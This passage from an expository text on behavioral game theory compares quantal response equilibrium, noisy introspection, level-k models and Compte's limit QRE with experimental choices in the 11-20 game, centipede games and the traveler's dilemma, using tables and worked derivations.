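QRE has no levels, only a noise level, which Goeree and colleagues estimated at 3.097 points from the same choices. This corresponds to a precision λ of 0.32 per point. The equilibrium is easy to calculate because a request wins the bonus only against the request one higher, so each share determines the next. If p(n) is the share of players who ask for n,

p(n) = p(20) × exp((20 × p(n + 1) − (20 − n)) / 3.097).

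Suppose that 12.3% of players ask for 20. Then 19 wins the bonus 12.3% of the time, which is worth 2.46 points and costs 1. Its share is

0.123 × exp((2.46 − 1) / 3.097) = 0.197.

In the same way, a 19.7% chance of the bonus makes 18 worth 1.94 points more than 20, so its share is

0.123 × exp((3.94 − 2) / 3.097) = 0.230.

Continuing down to 11 gives ten shares that add up to 100%, so 12.3% was the right starting value. No other value works, because raising or lowering it would move all the other shares in the same direction. The table compares these shares with noisy introspection and with the choices of the 72 students in the third stage, which Wolff (2023) breaks down in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*.

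| Request | Average payoff in the QRE | QRE | Noisy introspection | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20.0 | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| 19 | 21.5 | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 18 | 21.9 | 23% | 24% | 33% |
| 17 | 21.6 | 21% | 19% | 21% |
| 16 | 20.1 | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| 15 | 17.6 | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| 11 to 14 | 11.2 to 15.1 | 6% | 12% | 3% |

Both models predict a peak at 18 and closely match the shares for 17 and 19, but their distributions are too flat. As in Tel Aviv, fewer players chose 16 than QRE predicts.

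The discrepancy was larger in the first stage, when 28% of students asked for 19, 40% for 18 and 11% for 17, according to Wang and colleagues. A request for 17 would have earned 25 points on average against those choices, and a request for 19 about 21, yet more than twice as many students chose 19. A regular QRE requires 17 to be more common than 19. The two requests were equally common by the third stage, although the students had learned nothing about each other's choices in between. Some of this change may be due to chance, because the researchers found no significant differences between the stages.

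### Predicting the other five games

Goeree and colleagues estimated each model's parameters using only the basic version, with amounts from 11 to 20. They then used those parameters to predict choices in the other five games, including all three played by the other half of the students. Choo and Kaplan's comparison of fits did not include this harder test.

They scored the predictions on a scale based on the log-likelihood. A model scores 0% if it does only as well as treating every box as equally likely, and 100% if it does as well as giving each box the exact share of choices it received. A score of 80% therefore means that the model's log-likelihood is 80% of the way from the first benchmark to the second, not that it predicts 80% of choices correctly. A negative score means that the model does worse than random choice.

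The researchers tested versions of Nash equilibrium and level-k with two kinds of errors. Random errors are equally likely to land on any box, while payoff-sensitive errors follow the logit rule. In both cases, players do not expect others to make errors.

| Model | Log-likelihood, basic version | Score for choices, other five games | Score for beliefs, all six games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash, random errors | −465.6 | 25.3% | 44.3% |
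| Nash, payoff-sensitive errors | −431.9 | 62.7% | 44.3% |
| Level-k from 20, random errors | −386.8 | 16.9% | −5.7% |
| Level-k from 20, payoff-sensitive errors | −373.6 | 60.1% | −5.0% |
| Level-k from random choice, random errors | −396.2 | 39.4% | −2.0% |
| Level-k from random choice, payoff-sensitive errors | −372.7 | 48.5% | −0.9% |
| QRE | −386.3 | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Noisy introspection | −360.1 | 81.3% | 63.7% |

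In the basic version, both level-k models with payoff-sensitive errors fit better than QRE. But when the boxes were rearranged, QRE predicted much better than either of them, so a researcher who chose a model only by its fit in the basic version would have chosen the wrong one for the other games.

The most informative comparison is between noisy introspection and level-k from random choice with payoff-sensitive errors, because the two models have the same level 0, error rule and number of parameters. In noisy introspection, players also expect errors from the level below, which raises the score for choices from 48.5% to 81.3%.

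QRE and noisy introspection are almost tied. The researchers think QRE scores well partly because its higher noise level spreads its predictions over more boxes. QRE is right less often than noisy introspection, but its score suffers less when it is wrong.

These scores are based on the demanding assumption that each person stays at the same level in every game. When the researchers let levels change from game to game, the four level-k models scored between 35.7% and 69.3% for choices. The highest-scoring one, with a random level 0 and payoff-sensitive errors, gained the most among the payoff-sensitive versions but was still 10 points behind QRE. Noisy introspection rose to 82.8% for choices and 89.6% for beliefs, while QRE's scores stayed the same because it has no levels.

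In the abstract for a 2013 Tinbergen Institute seminar, *Noisy Introspection in the “11-20” Game*, the researchers wrote that their data "clearly refute the level-k model". The published scores are hard to reconcile with any level-k model whose players expect no errors, but they aren't evidence against reasoning in steps, since noisy introspection also involves steps.

### What students expected from each other

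The guesses in the third stage give more direct evidence about what players expect. In a level-k model, players above level 1 expect all their opponents to choose the same box. In the games with amounts from 11 to 20, none of the 216 guesses had all 23 opponents in one box, and 87% had them spread over three to seven boxes. With amounts from 1 to 10, 14 of the 216 guesses had all the opponents in one box. This is why all four level-k models predicted beliefs worse than random choice did.

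(The Nash score of 44.3% is not a pure prediction, because the researchers mixed Nash equilibrium with random guesses and chose the mixture that fitted the beliefs best.)

Goeree and colleagues took these spread-out guesses as evidence of common knowledge of noise. But players in a cognitive hierarchy would also spread their guesses over several boxes, without expecting any errors above level 0. The researchers left that model out because they found it performed much like some of the level-k or Nash models. The guesses also show only what students expected others to choose, not what they thought others expected them to choose.

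Noisy introspection predicted beliefs far better when it allowed each student's level to change between games. The students' guesses in each game therefore looked like those of some level, but that level often differed between games.

### Choices that people repeat

The total scores could not distinguish QRE from noisy introspection, so the researchers checked whether each student made the same choice every time they played the same game.

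| | Same choice all three times | Same choice twice | Three different choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 26.9% | 47.6% | 25.5% |
| QRE | 6.4% | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Noisy introspection | 16.5% | 46.1% | 37.4% |

In a QRE with a single noise level, everyone draws from the same distribution each time they play, so three identical choices are rare. Noisy introspection predicts more repetition because each person keeps the same level, and high-level players in the basic version nearly always make the same choice. The predictions of noisy introspection are significantly closer to the data than those of QRE, but they still differ significantly from the data.

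The students who never switched may have followed a fixed rule, or may just have remembered their earlier choice. Heterogeneous QRE, which lets the noise level differ between people, would also produce more repetition, but the researchers did not test this.

### Too many people take 20

QRE and noisy introspection share an error that the scores don't show. For each of the three versions, the next table compares the observed share of players choosing 20 with the share each model predicts at its estimated noise level.

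| Version | Observed | Nash | QRE | Noisy introspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 10% | 5% | 12% | 11% |
| Moderate | 18% | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| Extreme | 27% | 45% | 17% | 16% |

Both noisy models correctly predict that 20 becomes more popular, but in the extreme version of the game they predict too small an increase, with more than twice as many players choosing 19 as 20. In QRE, making choices much more precise would eventually raise the share choosing 20 towards the Nash prediction of 45%, but most of the other players would then choose 11 or 12.

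The shortfall was larger in Cologne, where Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Johannes Buckenmaier had 128 students play four games of the extreme type for *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*. The games differed in the size of the bonus and the steps between amounts. Depending on the game, 38% to 62% of students took 20, and 25% to 33% chose one of the two leftmost boxes.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also timed the decisions. In the basic version, students took longer over choices that require more steps of reasoning. In the extreme version, they chose 20 about 3.5 seconds faster than other amounts, but among the others, their times did not rise with the number of steps, even from two steps to eight or nine. This supports the view that students who chose 19 had not reasoned step by step along the row.

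Taking 20 in the extreme version is hard to justify by average earnings, because it earns more on average than 19 only if fewer than 5% of others choose 18. Risk aversion changes this very little, since a player with logarithmic utility prefers 19 if more than about 7% choose 18. *Choices in the 11–20 Game* offered risk aversion as a complement to the noise explanation, but its participants played only the basic version.

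Of the 47 Virginia students who suggested 19 or 20 in the extreme version, 34 wrote about securing a safe payoff. Many people may have disliked trading a larger certain amount for a smaller one. Seven wanted to stop the other team from winning the bonus, and choosing 19 guarantees that because no box lies to its left.

Wang and colleagues point out that if level 0 players choose as the Virginia students classified as level 0 did, the best response is 19, and the best response to 19 is 20. Level 1 players would then choose 19 and level 2 players would choose 20, which are the two popular choices. The same is true if level 0 players choose at random.

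This makes the extreme version easier for level-k to explain, but it is less consistent with what the students said about others. Of the 21 students whose messages revealed what they expected naive players to do, 13 expected them all to choose 20. The exact best response to that is 11. The researchers in Zurich had already tried a random level 0, and level-k still scored lower than QRE and noisy introspection across all the games.

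### Players whom neither model describes

Noisy introspection succeeded in Zurich but may not predict as well elsewhere. Emirahmetoğlu compared eight models using the choices of 161 students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. These students also chose boxes with different amounts, but they had to share the amount with anyone who chose the same box. Models with payoff-sensitive errors consistently predicted better than those without them, but the ranking otherwise changed even between very similar games.

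Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a quantal level-k model predicted better than the 2004 form of noisy introspection. In that model, level 2 players expect level 1 players' choices to be noisy but can be wrong about how noisy. It has five parameters, while the version used in Zurich has two.

Wolff found a more specific problem using a game in which two players each ask for 27, 30 or 33 and receive it only if they ask for different amounts. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players choose these amounts 26%, 34% and 40% of the time, and QRE also predicts that the shares rise with the amount. The 168 players instead chose them 31%, 21% and 48% of the time. Noisy introspection with the parameters from Zurich predicts 29%, 28% and 43%, a much smaller dip in the middle. Players' choices showed a similar dip in 14 versions of the game, but noisy introspection predicted a dip in only five of them.

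Wolff asked 58 of the players what they expected others to do. Just over half had beliefs that matched levels 1 to 3 of noisy introspection. Almost a quarter expected the middle amount to be the most popular and the other two to be about equally common. These players requested 27 unusually often, and without them the dip would have disappeared.

Wolff then found six students with similar beliefs among the 72 who had played the basic 11-20 game in Zurich. All six asked for 15 or 16, and they made half of all requests below 17. Given their own beliefs, asking for 19 would have earned them an average of 20.5 points, compared with 18.1 for asking for 15, so their choices don't look like noisy responses to payoffs. Wolff found no such group in the moderate and extreme versions, perhaps because the numbers were jumbled and had no obvious middle.

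Wolff ran another experiment to check that this was more than a label for odd choices. People stated their beliefs about one game and then played the basic 11-20 game. Of the 24 who expected the middle amount to be most popular in the first game, 29% asked for less than 17 in the second, compared with 9% of the other 74.

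## Letting stability set the precision, 2023 to 2025

Estimates of the precision λ based on people's choices differ widely between games. Compte instead calculates a precision from each game's payoffs alone and calls the resulting prediction the limit QRE. A first draft appeared in 2023, and the final article appeared in Games and Economic Behavior in 2025.

### Raising precision until play stops settling

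In Compte's account, λ rises with experience until sharper responses make everyone's behavior start to shift. Past results then become a poor guide, and precision falls again. The limit QRE is the behavior at the highest precision reached before this happens, and the procedure for finding it has four steps:

1. Start at λ = 0.
2. Raise λ slightly. Replace each player's choice probabilities with the logit response to the other's, and repeat until they stop changing. The result is a QRE.
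3. Check that the QRE is stable, which means that repeated responses return to it after any small disturbance.
4. If it is stable, go back to step 2. If not, or if the responses never settled, stop. The last stable QRE is the limit QRE.

The Up-Down game, in which the row player can win 9 with Up and Left and every other prize is 1, is a simple example of this. Suppose λ is 1 and column players start choosing Left one percentage point more often than in the QRE. Row players then choose Up 0.95 points more often, and in response column players choose Left 0.41 points less often than in the QRE. The disturbance is now 41% of its original size, and it continues to shrink.

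| Precision λ | Up in the QRE | Left in the QRE | Size of a disturbance after both have responded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 31% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 24% | 81% |
| 1.66 | 88% | 22% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% | 148% |

The limit precision is therefore about 1.66, and the limit QRE is 88% Up and 22% Left. A QRE still exists at λ = 2, but repeated responses don't lead to it. The share of Up keeps swinging between 60% and almost 100%, and the share of Left between 12% and 40%.

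In a game with more options, a change in any probability can affect many others. These effects form a matrix, and its eigenvalues show how much disturbances of different kinds grow or shrink in each round. A QRE is stable if the absolute value of every eigenvalue is below 1, and the limit precision is the point at which the largest first reaches 1. (In the Up-Down game, this value is the square root of the figure in the last column.)

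Zhuang, Di and Wu (2013), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, had already used repeated logit responses to separate stable QREs from unstable ones. They were answering the criticism that QRE fits better than Nash equilibrium only because it has a free parameter, the precision λ. They argued that λ is "not completely free", since a QRE can become unstable when λ is high enough. They used stability to rule out some values of λ, while Compte uses it to choose one.

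### Games without a pure equilibrium

Neither the Up-Down game nor the basic 11-20 game has a pure equilibrium. Compte proves that the limit precision of such games is finite, apart from special cases that depend on coincidences in the payoffs. If λ could rise without limit, the QRE would approach a mixed equilibrium, in which a player gives substantial probability to at least two options with the same payoff. When a small disturbance changes the difference between their payoffs by d, the logit rule multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(λ × d). Because neither probability is close to zero, the probabilities change roughly in proportion to λ × d. Once λ is large enough, this change is bigger than the disturbance that caused it, however small the disturbance.

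Near a pure equilibrium in which one option is clearly better, a small disturbance hardly changes anyone's choice, so high precision causes no such problem. But the procedure may stop before reaching that equilibrium, as it does in the centipede game.

### Changing the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as multiplying λ by four, so with the larger payoffs the procedure stops at a quarter of the previous precision and predicts the same choice probabilities. In the Up-Down game, the limit precision falls from 1.66 to about 0.42, and the prediction stays at 88% and 22%. This fits the 2000 experiment better than a fixed λ does, because choices there depended little on the scale of payoffs.

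Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, proved that a regular QRE with a fixed response rule can't make predictions that stay the same both when payoffs are rescaled and when a constant is added to them. It can come close only if its predictions are almost random. Limit QRE's predictions are unaffected by either change because its precision changes with the game.

The prediction may change, however, if only one player's payoffs change. Compte halved player 2's payoffs in a centipede game and found that exit dates hardly changed. The Up-Down game is more sensitive: quadrupling only the column player's payoffs changes the limit QRE from 88% Up and 22% Left to 72% Up and 27% Left. A fixed λ of 1 predicts a similar fall in Up, from 89% to 69%, so limit QRE solves only part of the problem with scale.

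### Precision at a price

Friedman (2020) also derives precision within the model in *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, but has players choose it at a cost. Each player first selects the λ that is best after subtracting its cost, taking the others' behavior as given. Everyone then plays a logit QRE in which these precisions can differ. Gressani (2015) had proposed a similar trade-off between costs and benefits in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*.

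Compte's and Friedman's models explain errors differently. If an opponent never changes behavior, a player in Compte's model eventually learns to choose the best option every time, because nothing disturbs the learning. In Friedman's model, the player still makes mistakes if avoiding them costs more than it earns. Higher stakes should therefore make choices more precise in Friedman's model if the costs of precision stay the same. A researcher who uses Friedman's model must also assume or estimate how the cost rises with precision, which Compte's procedure does not require.

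### How undercutting becomes a cycle

Compte first studies a simple centipede game in which each player chooses an exit date from 1 to 100. The pot equals the earlier date, and the player who chose that date gets 70% of it. If both choose the same date, they split the pot equally. Exiting one date before the other player is usually best, so successive best responses lead down to date 3.

With logit responses, the procedure stops much earlier, at λ = 0.3, where the most common exit date is 42. Above that value, the best exit date moves in cycles that start small and grow as λ rises. At λ = 10, it falls from 60 to 3, jumps back to 60 and starts to fall again.

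The jump occurs because so little is at stake at the early dates. Suppose the other player is certain to exit at date 3. Exiting at 3 pays 1.5, and exiting at any later date pays 0.9. At λ = 10, each later date is about 400 times less likely than date 3, but there are 97 of them, so their combined probability is 15%. Against a player who responds this way, exiting at date 63 pays about 4.1 on average, while exiting at 3 pays only 1.4. Players then choose late dates again, and the undercutting starts over. Late exits become rare enough for play to settle at date 3 only when λ reaches about 30.

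A larger share for the player who exits first makes undercutting more attractive, but it also makes play unstable at a lower precision. The limit precision falls from 0.79 when this share is 55% to 0.23 when it is 80%. As a result, the predicted exit dates vary less between these games than they would with a fixed λ.

### Predicted and observed endings

For the six-move game of 1992, with players choosing their exit moves in advance, the procedure stops at a λ of about 0.5 per dollar, close to the 0.61 that McKelvey and Palfrey estimated with agent QRE. The table compares the limit QRE with how the games ended in the first round, which Compte uses, and in all rounds.

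| Game ends at | Limit QRE | First round (29 games) | All rounds (281 games) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move 1 | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Move 2 | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Move 3 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Move 4 | 8% | 31% | 38% |
| Move 5 | 36% | 34% | 25% |
| Move 6 | 38% | 10% | 8% |
| Nobody takes | 7% | 3% | 1% |

The limit QRE correctly predicts that players will rarely take at move 1, but it also predicts that nearly three-quarters of games will end at move 5 or 6, later than most actually ended. Compte finds the same kind of error in Nagel and Tang's twelve-move game, where the choices imply that about 22% of games ended at move 7 and another 22% at move 8. In both games, the predicted endings are about as spread out as the real ones but come later.

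Compte tried two ways to correct this. Raising λ above its limit moves the predicted peak to the right place, but the predictions then cluster too tightly around it. Requiring player 2 to take at the last move improves the fit elsewhere, but some players passed there.

The error is in the opposite direction in the constant-total game of 1996. Limit QRE predicts that games will end most often at move 1, but in the first round of the six-move version, twice as many ended at move 2 as at move 1. Player 1s would have earned about $1.46 on average by passing at move 1 and taking at move 3, compared with $1.60 by taking at move 1.

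### Players who exited too early

The late exits predicted for games with a growing total could mean that the model is wrong or that players earned less than they could have. Compte therefore calculated what each exit move would have earned against players' actual choices. The table gives the results for the first round of the six-move game.

| Player 1 exits at | Share | Average payoff (cents) | Player 2 exits at | Share | Average payoff (cents) |
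| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move 1 | 0% | 40 | Move 2 | 10% | 80 |
| Move 3 | 12% | 145 | Move 4 | 35% | 287 |
| Move 5 | 63% | 379 | Move 6 | 41% | 429 |
| Never | 25% | 510 | Never | 14% | 267 |

Most player 1s planned to exit at move 5, although never exiting would have paid 510 cents, compared with 379. But the 510 figure depends on one player 2, the only one to pass at move 6 in the four first-round games that got that far. If that player had taken, never exiting would have paid player 1s about 205 cents. Across all rounds, taking at move 5 paid player 1s $6.40 and passing paid about $6.65 on average, which is nearly the same.

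The evidence is stronger for the moves just before that. Over all rounds, 53% of player 2s at move 4 took $3.20, although passing and then taking at move 6, if the game got that far, would have earned them $4.60 on average. At move 3, 21% of player 1s took $1.60, although passing and then taking at move 5, if the game got that far, would have earned them $3.45 on average.

Later experiments show the same tendency. On the 1992 payoff scale, player 1s would have earned 693 cents against the American chess players by never exiting, and 400 by exiting at move 5. Among Palacios-Huerta and Volij's students, no player 2 passed at the last move, so player 1s would have earned the most by exiting at move 5 (208 cents), but they most often chose to exit at move 3 (137 cents). In the twelve-move game, 26% of player 1s chose to exit at move 7, although waiting until move 11 would have earned them about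 40% more.

Compte suggests that with more experience, players would exit later and move closer to the limit QRE. The experiments offer little support for this. The limit QRE predicts an average exit at move 5.1, but in 1992 the average game ended at move 4.3 in the first round and 4.1 over all rounds, counting games that nobody ended as 7. Nagel and Tang's students did not start exiting later over 100 rounds. Compte also suggests risk aversion, which has the same effect on exits as slower growth in the total. This may be more plausible, because waiting puts a large certain amount at risk.

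### A precision for each bonus

In the traveler's dilemma of 1999, the limit precision falls as the bonus Δ rises, staying close to 3/Δ for bonuses between 10 and 80 cents. The next table shows the average claims implied by the limits Compte reports for four of the bonuses, using the same continuous approximation as the earlier QRE calculations.

| Bonus Δ (cents) | Limit precision (payoffs in cents) | Average claim, limit QRE | Average claim, QRE with one fitted λ | Observed average, last three rounds |
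| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.31 | 172 | 174 | 186 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 146 | 149 | 119 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 133 | 133 | 138 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 103 | 88 | 81 |

For the three smaller bonuses, limit QRE does about as well as the QRE that Capra and colleagues fitted to the claims, without using any of them. It also makes the same errors as that model for bonuses of 10 and 20. For a bonus of 80, it does much worse. The best claim in the limit QRE is 80, but precision is so low that the model predicts players will often claim far more.

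This gap for large bonuses depends on a narrow range of precisions. With a bonus of 80, play is unstable only when λ is between 0.04 and 0.07. If λ could rise above 0.07, play would become stable again, and claims would fall to 80 as precision increased. With a bonus of 20, the unstable range is wider, from 0.15 to 0.42.

Compte therefore added trembles, which are errors that don't depend on payoffs. A player aims at a claim but may land on one nearby, and the probability is multiplied by a factor q for each further cent from the target. If q is 0.6, the average miss is about 2 cents. Trembles of this size remove the barrier for bonuses above 40. Everyone then aims at 80, and since trembles can only raise such a claim, the average claim is 81.5, very close to the observed average for a bonus of 80. With a bonus of 20, the same trembles raise the limit precision only from 0.15 to 0.16, so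 the barrier remains.

Larger trembles have little effect on claims until they reach a certain size, when claims change suddenly. With a bonus of 10, increasing q from 0 to 0.9 raises the most common claim by only 3 cents. But when q is 0.93, so that players miss by about 14 cents on average, aiming at 192 becomes a Nash equilibrium of the game with trembles, and the procedure reaches it. Trembles can remove the barrier at either end of the range, depending on their size and the bonus.

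### The same prediction for two 11-20 games

In the basic 11-20 game, the procedure stops at a λ of about 0.4 per shekel. Goeree, Louis and Zhang's estimate from Zurich was similar, at 0.32 per point. The table compares the limit QRE with the students' requests in Tel Aviv. One column of predictions covers both versions, because the extra bonus in the cycle version requires the other player to ask for 11, which almost nobody does in the limit QRE.

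| Request | Limit QRE | Students, basic version | Students, cycle version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| 19 | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| 18 | 24% | 30% | 22% |
| 17 | 23% | 32% | 10% |
| 16 | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| 11 to 15 | 8% | 14% | 3% |

The most common request in the limit QRE is 18, and about two-thirds of requests are between 17 and 19. Compte gives this share as approximately 70%, not far below the students' 74% and 79%, and it hardly changes when players tremble. (Adding a few naive players who always claim 20 also makes little difference.)

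Compte infers that people may choose 17 to 19 even if nothing limits how many steps they can reason, and may keep doing so after long experience. The prediction allows for this, but learning can't explain the requests that the students in Tel Aviv made in a single round.

Limit QRE also fits the requests within this range much less well than it fits the totals. In the cycle version, 47% of students asked for 19, but limit QRE predicts that only 19% would. About 25% of requests in the basic version and 30% in the cycle version would have to change to match limit QRE, compared with 43% and 52% to match Nash equilibrium. Limit QRE is clearly better than Nash equilibrium in both versions, but it can't explain the jump in requests for 19.

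### Choices left to the researcher

Compte's procedure explains much of the variation in earlier estimates of λ without fitting any parameter to the data. It predicts a precision of about 0.5 per dollar in the six-move centipede game and 12 per dollar in the traveler's dilemma with a bonus of 25 cents, very close to the values researchers had estimated. A model with a single λ for all games cannot explain this difference.

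But the predictions depend on how players adjust. In the standard procedure, players switch completely to their new logit response in every round. Compte also let them move only a tenth of the way in the simple centipede game, and found that limit precision rose and exits came earlier. The effect is large in the Up-Down game, where slower adjustment raises the limit precision from 1.66 to about 6.6 and changes the prediction from 88% Up and 22% Left to 66% and 11%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 10%. Compte acknowledges that very gradual adjustment leads to Nash equilibrium in many games, and defends full adjustment as a way to measure how hard different games are to learn. Full adjustment is reasonable for that purpose, but this doesn't show that people adjust this way.

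In the centipede game, the prediction also depends on when players choose. Compte has them select an exit date in advance. In agent QRE, they choose move by move, and each choice depends only on later moves, so repeated responses always settle, first at the last move and then at each earlier one. Because this happens at any precision, the same procedure would keep raising precision until player 1 takes at move 1. But Hu and colleagues found that people play much the same way under both methods, so a stability limit that exists only when players choose in advance can't explain why they pass under both.

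The logit rule is also a modeling choice, and Compte tried an alternative that penalizes small losses less and large losses more than logit does. In its extreme form, players choose almost equally among all options that are good enough and avoid the rest. In the simple centipede game, this rule spreads exits more evenly over a range of dates.

Compte notes that errors may also come from limited experience of other players. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies players who see the choices of only a few randomly selected opponents and give a logit response to what they saw. Sampling adds noise and also makes players more likely to choose options whose apparent payoffs vary more from one sample to the next. In the 11-20 game, the payoff from asking for 20 is the same in every sample, while the payoff from asking for 17 depends on how many opponents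 in the sample asked for 18. The ordinary logit rule does not account for this difference. Osawa notes that models with sampling have often fitted experimental play better than QRE.

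## The costless-iterations version: the 11-20 game that quantal response does not fit

Compte's limit QRE predicts roughly the right share of requests from 17 to 19 in the basic and cycle versions of the 11-20 game, but not how those requests divide among the three numbers. In the costless-iterations version, the third that Arad and Rubinstein tested, it also gets the total share wrong. Changing the precision λ can't fix this, because under this version's rules no regular QRE can have the peak at 19 that appeared in the experiment.

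### The same cost for every number below 20

In the basic version, each step down costs a player another shekel, so students who stop at 17 may think a fourth shekel is too much to give up. Arad and Rubinstein designed the costless-iterations version to test this. A player who chooses 20 receives 20 shekels. A player who chooses any number from 11 to 19 receives 17 shekels, plus 20 more if the other player's number is exactly one higher. Moving from 20 to 19 therefore lowers the guaranteed payment by 3 shekels, but moving below 19 doesn't lower it any further.

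The equilibrium follows from the same reasoning as in the basic version. A player who chooses a number below 20 gives up 3 shekels for a chance at a 20-shekel bonus, so this is worthwhile only if the other player chooses the next number up with a probability of at least 3/20, or 15%. In equilibrium, each number from 20 down to 15 is chosen 15% of the time, and 14 is chosen the remaining 10%. Nobody chooses 13, because it would win the bonus only 10% of the time and pay 19 shekels on average.

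Fifty-three students played this version. The last column of the table shows what each number would have earned on average against their choices.

| Number | Equilibrium | Students | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15% | 15% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 15% | 40% | 20.0 |
| 18 | 15% | 21% | 24.9 |
| 17 | 15% | 9% | 21.2 |
| 16 | 15% | 4% | 18.9 |
| 15 | 15% | 4% | 17.8 |
| 14 | 10% | 4% | 17.8 |
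| 11 to 13 | 0% | 4% | 17.0 to 17.8 |

The students came from two groups. The first 27 were in the classes that also played the other two versions, and their results appear separately in Arad and Rubinstein's 2010 draft. In this group, 7% chose 20, 41% chose 19 and 26% chose 18. The other 26 were first-year economics students in a separate class. Subtracting the first group from the published totals shows that six students in the second group (23%) chose 20 and ten (38%) chose 19. Arad and Rubinstein judged the two groups very similar and combined them. The peak at 19 is about equally high in both, but the share choosing 20 is less certain because only eight students in total chose it.

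Removing the cost of further steps did not lead students to take more of them. About 84% chose a number from 17 to 20, not significantly different from the share in either of the other versions. Choices among 17, 18 and 19 were split almost the same way as in the cycle version (p = 0.96) but very differently from the basic version (p = 0.0001), in which 17 and 18 were the most popular. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the rules of this version draw attention to 20, as the extra bonus does in the cycle version. They conclude that cost does not explain why people stop after three steps.

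The rarity of 16 is weak evidence for this, because 16 would have earned only 18.9 shekels on average, so even a player who knew exactly how the others chose would have avoided it. The popularity of 19 is harder to explain. Students who chose it could have earned almost 5 shekels more on average by choosing 18, at no extra cost, but nearly twice as many chose 19 as 18. The difference in average payoff is about two and a half times its standard error.

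### Why no regular QRE has a peak at 19

In a regular QRE, players always choose a better option more often than a worse one. Suppose they choose 19 more often than 20. Then 18 wins the bonus more often than 19 does, because 18 wins against 19 and 19 wins against 20. Since 18 and 19 both guarantee 17 shekels, 18 is the better choice, so players must choose it more often than 19. In the experiment, players chose 19 more often than either 18 or 20, which can't happen in a regular QRE.

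The same reasoning limits how many players can choose each number. The students had no separate roles, so both players in the following argument have the same choice probabilities. Suppose at least 15% of players choose 20.

1. Choosing 19 then pays at least 17 + 0.15 × 20 = 20 shekels, as much as choosing 20. So at least as many players choose 19 as choose 20.
2. This means that 18 wins the bonus at least as often as 19 does, so at least as many players choose 18 as choose 19.
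3. The same step applies to 17 and to every number down to 11. Each of the ten numbers therefore has a share of at least 15%, for a total of at least 150%, which is impossible.

So in every regular QRE of this game with some response to payoffs, fewer than 15% of players choose 20. Choosing 19 then pays less than 20 shekels on average, which makes 19 less common than 20. That means 18 wins the bonus less often than 19 and is less common still, and so on down to 11. Since 20 is the most common of the ten choices, its share is above 10%. The combined share of 17, 18 and 19 is less than 45%, compared with 70% in the experiment.

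The next table shows two examples of the logit rule. The first uses λ = 0.32, which Goeree and colleagues estimated from the basic version in Zurich. The second uses λ = 0.6, roughly where Compte's procedure stops when applied to this version's payoffs.

| Number | Students | QRE, λ = 0.32 | QRE, λ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 40% | 12% | 14% |
| 18 | 21% | 11% | 14% |
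| 17 | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| 16 | 4% | 9% | 11% |
| 11 to 15 | 11% | 45% | 33% |

Greater precision brings the predicted shares closer to the Nash equilibrium, but it can never raise the share choosing 19 above 15%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the peak, because if each student had chosen 19 with a probability of 15%, the probability of 21 or more of the 53 doing so, as happened here, would be less than 1 in 10,000.

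QRE does much better in the basic version because each further step down costs more, and so needs a higher chance of the bonus to be worthwhile. Undercutting can become more popular for a few steps until the rising cost stops it, which produces a peak at 17 or 18. In the costless-iterations version, every step needs the same 15% chance of the bonus, so once undercutting became attractive, it would continue all the way to 11.

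At a λ of 0.6, QRE puts 15% on 20, the same as the students. The large error is at 19, where the prediction is about 25 percentage points too low. Compte's conclusion instead describes the problem as a weight on 20 that the method cannot explain, although earlier in the article Compte calls the weights on 19 in this version and the cycle version surprisingly large.

### Unequal precision and attitudes to risk

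Allowing precision to vary between players does not help. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone responds to the same average behavior and so faces the same expected payoffs. If 19 were more common than 20 on average, 18 would have a higher expected payoff than 19 for everyone. Precise players would choose 18 much more often than 19, and imprecise players slightly more often, so 18 would be more common than 19 overall.

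Risk aversion makes 19 less attractive relative to a certain 20 shekels. For a player who values money by its logarithm, 19 is as good as 20 only if the chance of the bonus is about 21%, rather than 15%. The share of players choosing 20 could then be as high as 21%, but the shares would still fall as the request falls from 20 to 11. If players liked risk so much that a bonus chance below 10% was enough to make 19 as good as 20, the order would reverse and 11 would be the most common choice.

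A mixture of cautious and adventurous players would not produce the peak either. Attitudes to risk affect how a player compares 20 with the other numbers, but every player prefers whichever of 18 and 19 is more likely to win the bonus, because the amounts at stake are the same. A model needs something else to explain the peak, such as players with mistaken beliefs or players who don't consider all ten numbers.

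### Adding players who always choose 20

Compte tried the second of these possibilities, extending the model so that a fixed share of players are naive and always choose 20. The others are strategic and give logit responses to the behavior of the whole population, including the naive players. The limit QRE procedure determines how the strategic players behave. In one variant they can choose any number, while in the other they choose only from 11 to 19, on the assumption that they have already decided to try for the bonus.

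The first variant predicts that 20 will be the most common choice, because some strategic players choose it as well as the naive ones. For the second, Compte reports a much better fit when 13% or 15% of players are naive, and elsewhere gives the combined share of 17, 18 and 19 as 64%, which would be close to the 70% in the experiment.

The published payoffs do not lead to this result. Suppose that 15% of players are naive and that strategic players choose only from 11 to 19. If at least 15% of all players chose 19, choosing 18 would win the bonus at least as often as choosing 19, so strategic players would choose 18 at least as often. By the same reasoning, each number down to 11 would also have a share of at least 15%. The nine shares would then total at least 135%, but strategic players make up only 85% of the population. So fewer than 15% of players choose 19, even fewer choose each of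 18 and 17, and the three numbers together account for less than 45% of choices.

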